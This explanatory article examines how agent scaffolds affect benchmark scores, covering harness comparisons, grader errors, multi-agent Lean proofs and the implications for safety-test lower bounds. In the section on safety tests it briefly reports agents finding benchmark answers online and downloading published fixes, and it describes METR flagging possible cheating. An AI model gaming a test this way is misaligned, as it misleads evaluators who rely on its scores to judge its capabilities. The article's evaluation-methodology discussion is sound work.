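Many developers expect better models to do on their own what once required scaffolding. This is most plausible for latent ability, because training can teach a model to write out its steps or format a tool call without examples in the prompt. Extra computation can move inside the model call, as when a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before answering, but the user still pays for it. Tools should last longest, because training can't supply this morning's news or the contents of a private file.

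If newer models can do on their own what scaffolds used to add, the choice of scaffold should matter less for them. It mattered a lot for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from GitHub. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites scores of 33 percent with little effort to draw out the model's abilities and 62.2 percent with much more.

Liu and Han ran newer models on the same benchmark in three harnesses. Two of them, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions, special file-editing tools and automatic shortening of the history. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is a coding agent that gives the model little more than a command line. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the larger of their two task sets, with a second number where they repeated the run unchanged.

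| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by roughly 2 to 9 points, while the strongest model beat the weakest by more than 20 points in every harness. The four models' average score differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and the minimal agent. Opus 5.5 had little room to improve on these tasks, but the harness made no clear difference on the 45 hardest problems either, and the model solved 36 to 38 of them in every run.

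The repeated runs are the most useful part of the design. On the hardest problems, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks in the median case, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. Many published comparisons run each harness only once. Zhipu AI, for example, advertises a harness that scores 2.4 points more than Claude Code with Zhipu's own model. Even with 445 tasks, Liu and Han's method would miss a true 5-point difference one time in five, so a vendor would need a much larger test to establish a gain half that size.

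METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gives a similar result for longer tasks. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It normally uses a plain ReAct loop or Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and others rate them. METR compared these with commercial harnesses by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was significant. The estimates are uncertain enough to allow a moderate effect, but not the large advantage that many programmers expected from the commercial products.

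#### A leaderboard and its grader

An earlier comparison favoured specialised scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research results and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

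On a third benchmark, in which agents change flight bookings for simulated customers, the leaderboard showed the agent with the general-purpose scaffold 13 points behind the specialised agent on tasks that used the booking database. Yangze Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced this gap to the grader, which ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way. The grader had run on 98 percent of the specialised agent's conversations but only 51 percent of the general-purpose agent's, and the software had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded all the conversations, the general-purpose agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap closed.

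The leaderboard had also counted some costs twice, so the reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs that Liu checked. Its maintainers confirmed both errors. The grading error does not affect the results on the other two benchmarks, but the cost comparisons are now less certain.

### Where the scaffold still makes a difference

Starace found the strongest evidence against absorption. In a preregistered experiment, five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a test that requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model used three scaffolds: ReAct, one with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and one that wrote a full plan before carrying it out. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder questions, the largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7,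 the strongest of the three Anthropic models. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault disrupted. If those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, so differences in access to information may explain part of the gap. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would normally have done themselves.

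Scaffolding can also compensate for a tight limit on context. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes for each of 169 programming tasks. With the full conversation in its prompt, the model solved 43. With the same weights, it solved 72 when code shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in if the model repeated itself or stalled. The same code also helped three other models. Developers using current models rarely have a window this small, but long tasks can fill a large one too.

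Some large score differences between scaffolds come from faults in the scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. In their own tests, OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. These results suggest that a broken scaffold can lower a modern model's score far more than a sophisticated scaffold raises it.

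More computation does not reliably help either. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 57.8 percent in one harness and 52.1 percent in another that used 65 times as many input tokens.

Absorption can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in a different one, while versions without that training varied much less. Such a model has learned to work with particular tools and formats, and still needs code that supplies them.

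### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Scaffolding also lets many agents work on one project. In August 2026, Anthropic began trying to have its model Claude write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the language Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents finished it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and about 6 billion output tokens. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, according to Anthropic's technical account.

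Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that stores a graph of which statements depend on which others. They could use the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof were in separate files, so many agents could work at once. Anthropic reports no controlled comparison, but the change from failure to a complete proof suggests that the platform added a lot.

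In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. This run used an early version of a newer model, with one agent leading and 999 helping. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as in the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long. They had general-purpose tools, including a command line, Git version control and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

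Comparing the two proofs can't show how much the better model contributed, because the model, the number of agents and the starting material all changed between them. The team using the newer model started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also gave each agent its own virtual machine. When 100 agents had shared one machine, the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The second proof still used a great deal of scaffolding, but it was general scaffolding rather than a system built for mathematics like Prove2Me.

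The second team generated about 2 billion tokens. At the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that would cost $80,000, excluding input tokens. A single agent generating 100 tokens a second would need about 230 days to produce as many, so the team saved time. Anthropic did not test whether one agent with the same number of tokens would have found the proof.

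The task also suited a large team unusually well because Lean rejects any proof that contains an error. One agent's mistake could waste work but could not reach the final result, as it can in an unchecked chain. Tests give software a weaker form of this protection. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000 and could test it by compiling the Linux operating system.

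These are a vendor's demonstrations of its own models, though Anthropic has also published less favorable results. *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble cooperating as equals. The hierarchy in the second Fermat run avoided much of that difficulty.

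### What a weak scaffold means for safety tests

Because safety testers can try only some of the possible scaffolds, their best result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best techniques available and that developers add a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. The low pass mark makes sense because a model with that success rate has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

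A score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if it wasn't inflated by luck or by access to the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents had found a benchmark's answers online, and the coding agents that downloaded published fixes would also have scored too high. A tester who tries many scaffolds on the same few tasks and reports the best result will also overestimate the model, because some of the best scaffold's lead will be luck.

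METR's comparison of harnesses shows how an evaluator can deal with errors in both directions. METR told the agents how many tokens they had left. It read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffolds, and corrected cases where the scoring code had rejected right answers over stray spaces or line breaks. It also used a language model to flag possible cheating and had people check the flagged cases. When Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, METR raised the limit to 32 million, and the estimate barely changed.

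According to Starace, METR treats its published time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. For its main study, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the time horizons still understated coding agents' abilities because METR did not test Claude Code or Codex. Someone from METR replied in a comment that METR had tested both.

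It is hard to decide how large a safety buffer should be. A buffer of 5 points would cover most of the differences that Liu and Han measured between working harnesses, but not the 28 points that Starace found for Opus 4.7. Budget also matters, as the second Fermat team generated 250 times as many tokens as METR first allowed Opus 4.5 for a run. Few individuals could afford that, but a government or a large criminal group could, so a test result is a useful bound only for attackers with a budget similar to the tester's.
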